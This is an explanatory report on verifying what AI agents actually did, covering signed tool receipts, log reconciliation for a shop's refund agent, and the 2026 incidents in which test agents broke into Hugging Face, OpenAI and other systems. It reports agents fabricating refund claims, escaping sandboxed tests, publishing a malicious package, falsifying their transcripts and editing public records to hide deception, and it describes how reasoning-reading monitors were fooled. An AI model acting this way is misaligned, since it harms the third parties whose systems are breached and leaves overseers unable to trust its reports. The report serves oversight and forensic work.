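*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that uses receipts to catch false statements in a model's report. NabaOS creates a receipt for every tool call it runs. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the time, the number of results and a few facts taken from the output, such as a sender's name or a price. NabaOS signs it with an HMAC, a type of keyed hash, using a secret key that the model can't access.

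The framework then gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. The model writes its report, labels the basis of each claim (such as direct tool output, an inference or an outside source) and cites a receipt where it can. A checking program looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts. If the refund agent reports a $40 refund and cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the program flags the claim. The claim "The customer seems annoyed" can pass as an inference if the customer's messages are in the tool output, but the program should flag it if the model labels it as a direct observation.

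Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented agent responses in four languages. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a deliberately inserted error, with 200 of each type.

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as the wrong sender | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
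| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The checks added about 12 milliseconds per response and raised false alarms on 4% of correct responses. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six equally common error types average 87%. It is unclear why 5.8% of the invented tool calls went undetected, since looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. The errors came from a script that altered correct answers, so the test doesn't show how well the system would catch a real agent's mistakes. Real models also leave out the labels in roughly 8% to 15% of responses, and the system then treats the whole response as unsupported.

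Basu writes that changing the number of results on a receipt would invalidate its signature, but the listed formula signs only the identifier, tool name, two hashes and time. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change "3 results" to "5 results" without invalidating the signature. An investigator could discover the change only by comparing the receipt with a saved copy of the tool's output. The framework should sign every field, which would be an easy change.

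A dishonest operator is a more serious problem because the operator controls the framework and its key. The operator can create a valid receipt for a refund that never happened, or delete the receipt for one that did. A customer can't check the receipt independently, because an HMAC uses the same key for signing and checking. If the shop gave the customer the key, the customer could forge receipts too. These receipts help an honest shop check its own model, but in a dispute with someone else they are little better as evidence than the shop's own word.

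The receipts also can't show that a tool's reply was true. If the refund server is connected to the test environment, the framework will sign a valid receipt for a successful refund even though no money moved.

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes a similar system in which a local service beside the agent signs each tool call. Gupta claims that an agent can't perform an undetected operation, but this is true only if every route to the outside world goes through that service. The reported performance is also uncertain, because the text reports that the system detected problems 12.4% faster than ordinary log monitoring, while the figures in the results table work out to 45%.

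### How Sello works

Sello is designed for people who don't trust the company that runs their agent. Suppose the kitchenware shop rents its refund agent from a software company, and the agent calls the payment processor directly. The shop is now the agent's owner and the software company is its operator. Figuera sets out the following steps:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token, a signed file that shows it may act for the shop. The token also contains the shop's public encryption key. The agent can't substitute another key without invalidating the token's signature.
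2. The processor checks the token, then carries out the refund or refuses it.
3. The processor writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
4. The processor encrypts the receipt with the shop's public key, so that only the shop can read it.
5. The processor signs the encrypted receipt with its own key.
6. The processor sends it to a public log, which returns proof that the receipt is included.

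To find its receipts, the shop computes a hash of the token and searches the log for it. For each result, it checks the proof from the log, looks up the processor's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents. The software company can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the processor's signing key.

The receipt contains hashes, not the refund amount. If the shop has a copy of the $40 request, it can hash the copy and check whether the result matches the hash in the receipt. Without a copy, the shop can't read the amount from the receipt unless the processor included it in an optional field.

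The log is append-only, meaning that entries can be added but not changed or removed without detection. It hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single value, the root, is left. For four entries A, B, C and D:

root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

Changing any entry changes the root. Independent witnesses sign the root, so it is hard for the log's operator to replace it secretly. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies H(D) and the combined hash of A and B, and anyone can then recompute the root. For a log with a million entries, such a proof needs only about 20 hashes.

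A receipt is 467 bytes, whatever the size of the request. On a laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. The shop could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The log was simulated on the same machine, so these times exclude sending a receipt over the internet. Figuera suggests that services reply to the agent immediately and send the receipt to the log afterward.

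If the processor's reply about the teapot gets lost, such a receipt in the log could still show that the processor reported a successful refund. A missing receipt is less informative because it may still be on its way to the log. If the refund later failed, the processor would need to issue another receipt.

### Why stolen keys depend on the log's time

Suppose someone steals the processor's signing key on Monday and the processor revokes it on Wednesday. On Thursday, the thief signs a false receipt and dates it the previous Sunday. If the shop relied on the date in the receipt, it would accept the forgery. Sello uses the time the log added the entry, which the thief can't backdate, so the shop rejects the receipt.

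A forgery that reached the log on Tuesday would still pass, because the key was valid then. The processor could move the revocation time back to Monday, but the shop would then also reject the genuine receipts from Monday to Wednesday. A genuine receipt from just before noon on Wednesday could also fail if it reached the log a few seconds late. The shop may keep its copy of the key registry for up to 24 hours, so it could accept forgeries for up to another day before it learned of the revocation.

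### What Sello leaves open

Sello produces no receipt when the agent makes no call or calls a service that doesn't use Sello, so an empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted elsewhere. Figuera suggests that selected services publish regular "heartbeat" receipts, whose absence would reveal interference, but hasn't built this. The operator could also block the heartbeats.

A service can collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. When several services take part in an action, the shop can compare their receipts, but a simple refund may involve only the processor. Even an honest processor may have an interest in how it describes its own mistakes. The PCAOB requires auditors to consider any such bias they know of when choosing whom to ask for confirmation.

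The log's proof covers each receipt separately. If the shop has 20 receipts in the log and a search returns ten, all ten will pass every check, and nothing will show that the other ten are missing. The log's search index may have missed them, or its operator may have withheld them. Figuera describes three remedies. The log could sign a statement that the search results are complete, the shop could download the whole log and search it locally, or services could send each receipt to several independent logs. The current version of Sello doesn't guarantee completeness by any of these methods.

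Keita and Homan address a similar gap in their system for certifying experiments. Researchers might run an experiment many times and submit only the best result, so the system registers every run, including failed ones, and includes the total in the final record. A processor could likewise number the receipts for each token and publish the latest number, which would expose missing entries.

Sello's biggest limitation is that no service had adopted it when Figuera described it in May 2026. Services bear the cost of issuing receipts and get little in return. Figuera hopes that regulation, customer demand or payment terms will change this.

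### Why neither side wants to sign first

A service may also want a receipt from the agent. Suppose the processor is willing to sign a receipt for the $40 refund but wants the agent to sign an acknowledgement that the reply arrived. Without that acknowledgement, the shop could later claim it never heard back and blame the processor for a duplicate refund. Each side would prefer to have the other's signature before giving its own.

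Computer scientists call this the fair-exchange problem. A fair protocol guarantees that either both sides get what they were promised or neither does. In 1999, Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved that no protocol can guarantee this without a trusted third party. The basic reason is easiest to see when the two sides take turns sending messages. Neither has the other's signature at the start and both do at the end, so one message must be the first to give someone a complete signature. The recipient of that message can then stop, leaving the sender without one.

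Splitting the signatures into many small parts reduces the advantage of stopping early but doesn't remove it. A third party can collect both signatures and release them together, though it then has to handle every transaction. In another design, the two sides exchange signatures directly and contact the third party only if one of them stops. The third party can then complete the exchange or cancel it.

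Sello avoids a full exchange because the processor's receipt doesn't require an acknowledgement. But the agent still has to send its request first, and the processor could carry it out and withhold the receipt. Where the agent is buying something, a contract can discourage this by paying the service only for calls with a published receipt, so that the service loses money by withholding one. Figuera proposes linking receipts to payment to encourage adoption.

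### What agents' payment mandates prove

Payment companies have introduced their own signatures for purchases by agents, most of which are meant to show that the agent had permission to buy. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which calls these signed permissions "mandates". Visa and Mastercard also announced schemes that year. The table describes the 2025 versions.

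| Item | Who signs or issues it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 intent mandate | The user signs it | Authority to buy within stated limits while the user is absent |
| AP2 cart mandate | The merchant signs the offer and the user approves it | Authority for particular goods at a particular price |
| AP2 payment mandate | The user authorises it | Authority to pay, with a notice to the card network and bank that an agent is involved |
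| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs its web request | That a recognised agent sent this request to this merchant |
| Mastercard's agentic token | Mastercard issues it in place of the card number | That the payment used a credential set up for an agent |

Suppose a customer authorises an agent to buy a white teapot for up to $50. The signed intent mandate is good evidence of that limit, but it doesn't show that the agent ordered a teapot, that the merchant received the order or that anyone charged the card. With the cart mandate, an investigator can also compare the teapot ordered with the one the customer approved.

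None of these items proves that the payment went through, because all of them exist before it is complete. The shop still needs the bank's approval of the charge and the processor's later record of the transfer. The mandates are even less useful for the shop's refund agent, because they record only a customer's permission to spend money. For a refund, the shop would need its own signed approval, such as the fraud checker's one-time code, to show that the refund was allowed, and the ledger to show that it went through.

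### When a service issues no receipts

Since few services sign receipts, the shop usually has to collect its own confirmations. The quickest way is to send the processor a status query. The shop should ask for all refunds on the charge, much as auditors use a blank form to ask an open question. Looking up only the refund ID from the trace would show whether that refund exists, but not whether there was another. The shop should save the full reply with the time of the query.

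A statement or export for the whole period is better for finding unreported actions, because the shop doesn't have to know what to ask about. The shop should get it directly from the processor's website or programming interface. A file supplied by the agent or its refund server is an indirect confirmation. When auditors receive a bank's reply from anyone other than the bank, they ask the bank to send it again directly to them.

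Many services also offer webhooks, which are messages they send automatically to a chosen web address when something changes. The shop can learn from a webhook that a refund failed weeks after the agent finished. It should receive webhooks on a system the agent can't alter, and expect some to arrive late, twice or out of order. A missing webhook doesn't prove that nothing happened, just as a bank's silence doesn't prove that it agrees with a negative request.

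Stripe signs the webhooks it sends to a shop with a secret that the shop also has. The signature shows the shop that a message came from Stripe, but it wouldn't convince a suspicious customer, since the shop could have used the secret to produce the same signature. To convince someone else, the shop could log in to Stripe's website while that person watches, or ask Stripe to write to them directly.

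The processor's records don't show whether the customer received the money, so the shop can ask a sample of customers. It should take their contact details from the original orders, not from the agent's trace. "What refund did you receive, and when?" is a better question than "Did you receive $40?" because it doesn't supply the answer. An email asking customers to reply only if something is wrong would take less work, but many people would ignore it.

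If the shop gets answers about 60 randomly chosen refunds and all 60 refunds were correct, up to about 5% of its refunds could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. A refund shouldn't count as correct if the customer doesn't reply. The shop can follow up with the customer or, for a card refund, use the reference number that helps the customer's bank trace the payment. It should also check every unusually large refund, since a random sample could easily miss the few that matter most.

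For some actions, such as a message sent through a service that keeps no history, there may be no one to ask and no record to query. The shop should list these actions as unconfirmed, along with the methods it tried, and leave them out of the total it reports as matched.

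## Sorting and investigating the entries that do not match

The shop can reconcile a full day of refunds using its own export from the processor. In an invented example, the agent's history for one Tuesday lists 200 refunds, the gateway log has 206 refund requests, and the processor's ledger shows 201 refunds. Because the history and the ledger differ by only one, a busy manager might assume that one entry is late and not investigate further.

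These totals count different things. The history counts logical actions, with 199 from the trace and one refund that appears only in a final report. The gateway counts attempts. The processor's total counts effects, meaning refunds created on Tuesday that had succeeded or were still pending when the shop exported the ledger after midnight.

The shop eventually finds this behind the totals:

| What happened | Actions | In the history | Requests at the gateway | Refunds at the processor |
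|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean match | 188 | 188 | 188 | 188 |
| Sent twice and refunded twice | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Sent twice under one key and refunded once | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Success claimed, but no request sent | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Timeout, with no refund by the cut-off | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Request accepted and later rejected | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Request and refund missing from the history | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
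| Refund in the ledger only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 203 | 200 | 206 | 201 |

A bridge starts from one total and adds or subtracts each group of differences until it reaches another:

history to gateway: 200 + 3 + 4 − 2 + 1 = 206

history to processor: 200 + 3 − 2 − 2 − 1 + 1 + 2 = 201

In the first bridge, seven repeated requests and one missing from the history raise the total, and two claims without a request lower it. In the second, six refunds that the history doesn't account for raise the total, and five that it lists but the ledger lacks lower it, so the totals differ by only one despite eleven exceptions. The four repeats under one key don't appear in the second bridge because the processor carried out each refund only once.

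A bridge that balances can still contain a wrong explanation. One of the two claims without a request came from a cached reply and the other was fabricated. If the shop mistakenly classified both as fabrications, neither bridge would change.

### Which entries come first

Before investigating, the shop should copy any record that might disappear. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines the files left by OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's computer. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours. Restarting such an agent to see whether a fault recurs could therefore destroy the evidence of the original fault.

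The shop should then rank the exceptions by how much harm they could do and whether it can still undo it. It doesn't yet know the causes, so it should consider the worst one the evidence allows. The three refunds missing from the history come first, because the shop could lose more money at any moment if a thief has the processor credentials or the agent has found a route around the gateway. The shop may want to suspend the credentials involved until it knows the cause.

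The three extra refunds come next because the shop may still be able to stop them. Stripe lets users cancel some card refunds for a short period, and only from its dashboard. Five other customers may still be waiting for money: two whose refunds have no corresponding request, two whose refunds timed out and one whose refund the processor rejected. The shop can pay them later, but it has less time to retry the two that timed out, because a safe retry depends on a key that may expire after 24 hours. The four repeats under one key can wait.

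For actions that don't involve money, an unmatched email or deletion should rank above an unmatched lookup. Nobody can unsend an email, and a deleted file may be recoverable only until the next backup replaces the old one. The shop shouldn't assume that the agent took more care with actions that are hard to undo. In LIMBO, Li found that after an ambiguous error, agents repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

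### Ruling out the ordinary causes

For each entry that does not match, the team tests the possible causes in a fixed order. It rules out timing first, then retries and caching, then gaps in the logs and errors in matching. It should infer that the agent fabricated an action or failed to report one only after ruling out these other causes, which are usually quicker to check and can each produce the same mismatch as a false claim.

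Vispute and Kadam's reconciler skips this sorting. If it compared this Tuesday's history with the gateway log, it would raise ten alarms about hidden or fabricated actions, of which only two would be correct.

People can suffer badly when an organisation assumes the worst cause of a mismatch. The UK Post Office denied that Horizon, the accounting software used in its branches, could be to blame for unexplained shortfalls. In 2009, Computer Weekly reported that some of the people who ran branches had lost their jobs, gone bankrupt or gone to prison. A High Court judge later criticised the Post Office's "refusal to consider any possible alternatives", which continued despite expert evidence of numerous bugs.

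Each ordinary cause needs evidence of its own, since "probably a retry" is as much a guess as "probably a lie".

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Timing difference | The matching refund, created after the cut-off and linked to the original request | A request sent close to midnight |
| Harmless retry | Two requests with the same key and one refund | Two requests with the same amount |
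| Duplicate refund | Two refunds from separate requests, and only one refund due | Two equal refunds on one charge |
| Cached reply | An earlier call with the same arguments and an identical result | A missing gateway entry |
| Logging gap | A crash, a restart or other entries missing from the same period | One missing entry |
| Matching error | A person's finding that two leftover entries record the same action | Similar amounts |
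| Someone else's action | The request's source, and confirmation from the person who made it | A missing trace entry |

Timing explains two of the fifteen unmatched actions, which leaves thirteen. At nine on Wednesday morning, the shop queries the processor again and finds that one of the timed-out refunds went through at 12:20 a.m. It also finds that the processor had first accepted the rejected refund as pending, because the shop's balance was too low, and that the refund failed when the customer disputed the charge with her bank. The trace correctly recorded the acceptance, but nothing updated it afterwards.

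The gateway log contains two requests for each of seven refunds. According to Stripe's *The Event object*, the notification of a change includes the ID of the request that caused it and any idempotency key sent with that request. In four cases, the original request and the retry used the same key, and the processor issued one refund. In the other three, they used different keys, and the processor issued two.

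The shop then looks for something the three duplicates have in common. SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results*, guidance for forensic examiners, explains that digital forensics is far more prone to systematic errors than to random ones. A software fault produces the same wrong result whenever a particular condition occurs. All three duplicates came after a 2 p.m. update that made the refund server create a new key for every attempt, and the four harmless retries came before it. The shop should reverse the update before working on individual refunds, because the next timeout could produce another duplicate.

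One of the two claims without a request has a full trace entry, but its refund ID also appears in an earlier entry. The customer had received two cracked cups at $12 each, and the agent made a separate call for each cup. The framework's cache, which was supposed to store only order lookups, returned the first call's reply instead of sending the second call. If the framework had replayed its log after a restart, the trace would contain the same pair of entries, but the customer would be owed nothing more. The shop therefore has to read the conversation before it sends another $12.

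The second timed-out refund still isn't in the ledger at 9:40. The shop resends the stored request with its original key, which is safe even if the first request is still on its way. The new refund has Wednesday's creation time and the reply has no replay header, so the original request never took effect. The shop has explained nine actions in this stage, and four are left.

Stripe's *View API request logs* explains how to filter an account's requests by source, either the dashboard or the programming interface that software uses. The two refunds found only in the ledger both came from the dashboard. That doesn't show who issued them, because an agent with a web browser and a staff login could also use the dashboard. The shop asks its staff, and a colleague confirms that she issued both refunds after customers phoned.

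The last two exceptions are a $22 claim without a refund and a $30 refund without a claim. They could be records of the same action if the agent refunded the wrong order or entered the wrong amount, so a person should compare them before treating them as separate. They come from different runs, six hours apart, and the conversations involve different customers.

The $30 refund might also be recorded in a part of the history the shop didn't export. In OpenClaw, scheduled tasks and subagents can write to separate files, and deleting a session only renames its transcript. One trace entry can also cover several actions. *AgentSpy* (2026) notes that the smallest unit in such a record is a single tool call, shell command or piece of code, so an entry for a script might not show a refund the script requested. The shop searches the other files and reads the scripts from that run, but finds no record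 of the refund.

### When a missing entry counts as evidence

Courts have a similar problem when a party wants to use a missing record to prove that something never happened. UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records [Rule 803(7)]* quotes North Carolina's rule, which allows such evidence if the organisation regularly made and kept records of such matters, unless the circumstances suggest that the record is untrustworthy. *Absence Of Business Records*, a chapter on the matching federal rule, gives the example of a stolen rental car. To show that no customer had rented it, a witness can testify that the company's computer had no record of a rental for that time. This is useful evidence because a rental company normally records every rental.

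A gateway log supports the same reasoning only if the refund server rejects calls that bypass the gateway, and the gateway was logging every call at the time and has kept the entries since. The shop can check the first condition by trying to send a harmless order lookup directly to the server, bypassing the gateway. For the second, it can look for unbroken sequence numbers and for other calls logged shortly before and after the claimed refund.

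If the shop can't establish coverage, it should leave the question open. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) allow three results when checking an agent's compliance with a rule: it complied, it violated the rule, or the record can't settle the matter. They prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field the rule requires, the record can never settle the matter, however many events the log contains. If a gateway doesn't log order numbers, the shop may therefore be unable to tell from its log whether the agent requested a refund for order 1063 during a busy hour.

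Coverage figures don't solve this problem. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of how many phases of a run appear in the record can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody logged. They suggest recording a marker when each phase begins and ends. With these markers, the shop would know to look at a refund phase that began but never ended.

### The standard for fabricated and unreported actions

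The agent told a customer on Tuesday morning that it had refunded $22 for a broken lid. To conclude that it fabricated the refund, the shop needs all of the following:

- a specific claim that the refund had happened, not a promise or a plan
- a complete trace of the run with no refund call
- no request in a gateway log that covers the path, and no sign of another route to the processor
- no refund on that charge at the processor, whether pending, completed, failed or cancelled, after any possible delay has passed
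- no likely matching error, such as a refund to another order
- nothing in the model's input that gave it grounds for the claim

The fourth check has to query the live account for every refund on the charge. The last check rules out an honest error, such as repeating a subagent's false report. In this case, the trace shows an order lookup followed by the closing message, and the model's input contains no mention of a completed refund. The evidence supports fabrication, though it doesn't show whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

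These checks work best when the records can't fail together. In *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, Casey (2025) teaches investigators to compare how well the evidence fits each competing explanation, because they observe only the results of an event. Suppose one refund claim in 2,000 is fabricated, and the gateway log misses one genuine request in 500. When a claim has no gateway entry, a logging gap is four times as likely as a fabrication, so the probability of fabrication is only 20%.

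The shop then finds that the ledger has no refund either. A fabricated refund would never appear there. A genuine request that the gateway failed to log might be missing from the ledger one time in 100, perhaps because the processor refused it. The odds of fabrication therefore rise from 1:4 to 100:4, a probability of about 96%. But if the shop had searched both records for the wrong order number, the second search would add almost no evidence.

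To call an action unreported, the shop has to show that it took effect, that this agent caused it, and that it is missing from the whole history. The $30 refund is in the ledger, and the gateway entry has the agent's own credential and the number of one of its runs.

That shows that an action went unreported, but not that anyone concealed it. If the framework crashed before it saved its latest batch of entries, the other calls from those seconds should be missing too. If only the refund is missing, someone or something may have removed it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* treats a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the session transcript as a possible sign of tampering. Research in 2026 found that agent systems seldom protect their records from silent changes, so an agent with write access could alter its own trace. Here, the trace lacks every entry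 from the same four seconds and the operating system logged a crash, so the shop records a logging failure as the likely cause.

### Correcting without a second error

A correction is a new action, and it can go wrong in the same ways as the original action. The shop should query the processor immediately before sending money, in case a colleague has already fixed the problem. It should also store one key with each correction, so that two colleagues who both send it don't pay the customer twice.

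The rejected refund is the easiest mismatch to make worse. The history shows that the customer was due a refund, and the ledger shows that she didn't get it. But she has disputed the charge, so sending another refund could credit her twice if her bank also returns the money. Stripe therefore recommends accepting or challenging the dispute instead.

For each of the three duplicates, the shop has to reverse the extra refund and leave the one that was due. LIMBO includes a similar task, in which the agent must refund a duplicate charge and keep the original, and Li's grader counts a refund of the original as separate damage. If the shop cancels one of the extra refunds in time, the processor's total for Tuesday falls to 200, which matches the history's total even though ten exceptions remain. For the other two refunds, the shop can accept the loss or ask the customers to return the money. It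 shouldn't charge their cards again without their agreement.

The shop should also correct its records, keeping every original entry and adding new ones. Accounting software often works this way. In an example from Frappe's *Immutable Ledger in ERPNext*, when someone cancels a $120 maintenance expense, the program keeps the original debit and credit and adds opposite rows for the same amount. If the shop's books include the $22 refund because the agent claimed it, the bookkeeper should reverse it the same way.

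Reversing a duplicate refund in the books would be wrong, because that money did leave the account. The books should show both refunds and, if the shop recovers one, a third entry for the recovery.

Editing or deleting the original entry would destroy evidence. The agent's false claim about the broken lid explains why the customer stopped asking for her money, and it may help the shop find out why the model made that claim. An unchanged record also lets someone reproduce the figures the shop relied on at the time. *One for the Treble, Two for the Time* (2026), from the ledger database maker TigerBeetle, separates recording entries from reporting on them. It resolves a $4.50 difference in what someone owes by adding an adjustment, which corrects the report without changing the earlier entries.

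Each correcting entry should identify the original, state what was wrong and what the evidence supports, and record who made the correction and when. When the shop adds the unreported $30 refund to the history, it should label the entry as a later addition. Otherwise, a reader could take the entry as proof that the agent reported the refund.

The shop should also flag the original entry as corrected without changing its content. *Reversal Adjustment*, a software design guide on Martin Fowler's website, recommends marking an adjusted event so that nobody adjusts it again. Without a flag, a second employee who finds the unmatched $12 claim next week could refund the cup again, and by then the processor may no longer have the key.

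By Wednesday evening, the ledger contains four refunds that belong to Tuesday's actions: the one that went through at 12:20 a.m., the one the shop resent, the $12 refund for the cup, and the $22 refund for the lid. Each needs a link to its Tuesday entry. Otherwise, all four could look like unreported actions when the shop reconciles Wednesday's records.

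## Whose records revealed the agent incidents of 2026

The kitchenware shop compares its records every day. In the agent incidents that became public in 2026, the comparison usually began only after an alarm or news of another incident, when the agents had been active for days or months. Several of these incidents happened during tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The evidence from the agents' side was mainly transcripts, which contain an agent's trace and the model's written reasoning.

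### Four days between Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software had flagged the intrusion earlier that week by connecting several security signals. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but didn't know which model was behind them.

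The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's own monitoring had raised alerts about such tests before the break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On June 27, on-call staff traced unusual activity to one of the tests and decided they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken over an internal software server, so they took it offline and preserved its storage. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13.

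OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact by July 17, but OpenAI was asking as a customer whether the intrusion had affected its own data. On July 19, OpenAI received another internal alert, but nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and the third-company storage account that held the agents' files.

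Few unrelated incidents would share a stolen credential, a server name and a storage account, so these details were much stronger evidence of a connection than similar dates. The companies made the connection within a day of comparing them. They could have made it sooner if OpenAI had searched its agents' outgoing traffic for Hugging Face's addresses after the July 16 announcement. Hugging Face could also have sent OpenAI the server name on July 17, if it had found the name by then.

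While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside computer that the agents used as a base. It then matched these with its own platform logs. Its later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13. Because it had the agents' logs, the company could start the timeline two days before they entered its systems. Most organisations in its position would have only their own logs.

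Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. But investigators later read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Both companies' logs were too long for people to read in full, and software that blocks dangerous requests made it harder to analyse them with AI. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. An organisation that plans to analyse incident logs with a model should therefore test it on logs containing real attack commands before an incident.

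### What METR could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged through an internal server, and on about 1,300 transcripts. The server's software stored the messages independently of the agents' transcripts, but OpenAI held both sources, and neither came from Hugging Face.

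OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set might be incomplete, and OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. METR then took 100 random messages from the server and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the dataset contained only a little over 90% of that activity. An operator can use the same test to estimate how much of an outside record its traces account for.

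The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

METR also found false entries in roughly 7% of transcripts, where agents had experimented with making the transcript show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. It found no successful deletions but couldn't rule them out. The copy of the message board may also be inaccurate, because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored the messages, though METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered them. Hugging Face's logs could have provided a further check on commands that reached its systems.

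METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read the transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called this AI analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express, because the agents' reasoning often swayed it. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Models that match reports to traces have shown similar leniency, but here it affected the investigation of a real attack. Another analysis missed a large amount of data, and a third reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. METR checked what it could by hand and expects that some errors remain.

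OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, considers that break-in probably more important. The researchers could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices, and their task did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved during that period, but not of everything they did.

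### The transcripts that Anthropic's search missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on July 23 and found three incidents the next day among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

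These organisations may still have had the activity in their logs. But they hadn't recognised it as an intrusion, and without a date or address to search for, they would have had to find a few entries among ordinary traffic.

An outside service did detect part of one incident. A model had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had downloaded and run it. PyPI's records could show the package and the account that published it, but Anthropic needed its own transcript to link them to a test.

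Anthropic's search also missed an incident. Anthropic later explained that it had used AI agents to search the transcripts so that it could disclose the results quickly. The agents overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set, which contained a fourth incident from January, while assembling transcripts for METR in August.

Anthropic started from an incomplete set of tests because its search missed some that had internet access. A list of test machines with outside connections, taken from network logs, would not have depended on an AI agent's reading of the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

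Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but four cases are too few to estimate how many incidents the search might miss.

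The model that published the package repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident because they accepted this model's explanation. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claim about what the models had believed, which it had based on what they wrote. A network log doesn't contain the model's explanation, so that explanation can't affect a simple rule that flags any outside connection from a supposedly sealed test.

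Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and its employees may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, compared with METR's six days at OpenAI.

### Services Australia and the UK AI Security Institute

The access at Services Australia, the government agency that handles welfare payments, took place on June 18. OpenAI knew about it in August and notified the agency on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened. At least ten days of that delay came after OpenAI knew, so better matching of records couldn't have prevented them. To confirm the access, the agency would need a log that still covered June 18.

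The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found its incident much faster. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved.

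The agents' activity had begun on July 25, three days before the alarm. The institute had the transcripts throughout, but nobody monitored them during the test. It later reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them. The institute knew where to look because of the network alert, but the transcripts also revealed actions that had triggered no alert.

A maintainer of the software project had also recognised the malicious change and refused to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Investigators should therefore get the page's edit history from the service as well as the current version, because an agent may be able to rewrite the page.

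### Messages on public wikis

Agents also left messages on public websites. Reuters reported that a moderator of DSEwiki, a German wiki, began deleting the agents' pages in June. The agents created backup pages, and on June 19 one of them warned the others about the deletions. Nobody publicly linked the pages to OpenAI until September.

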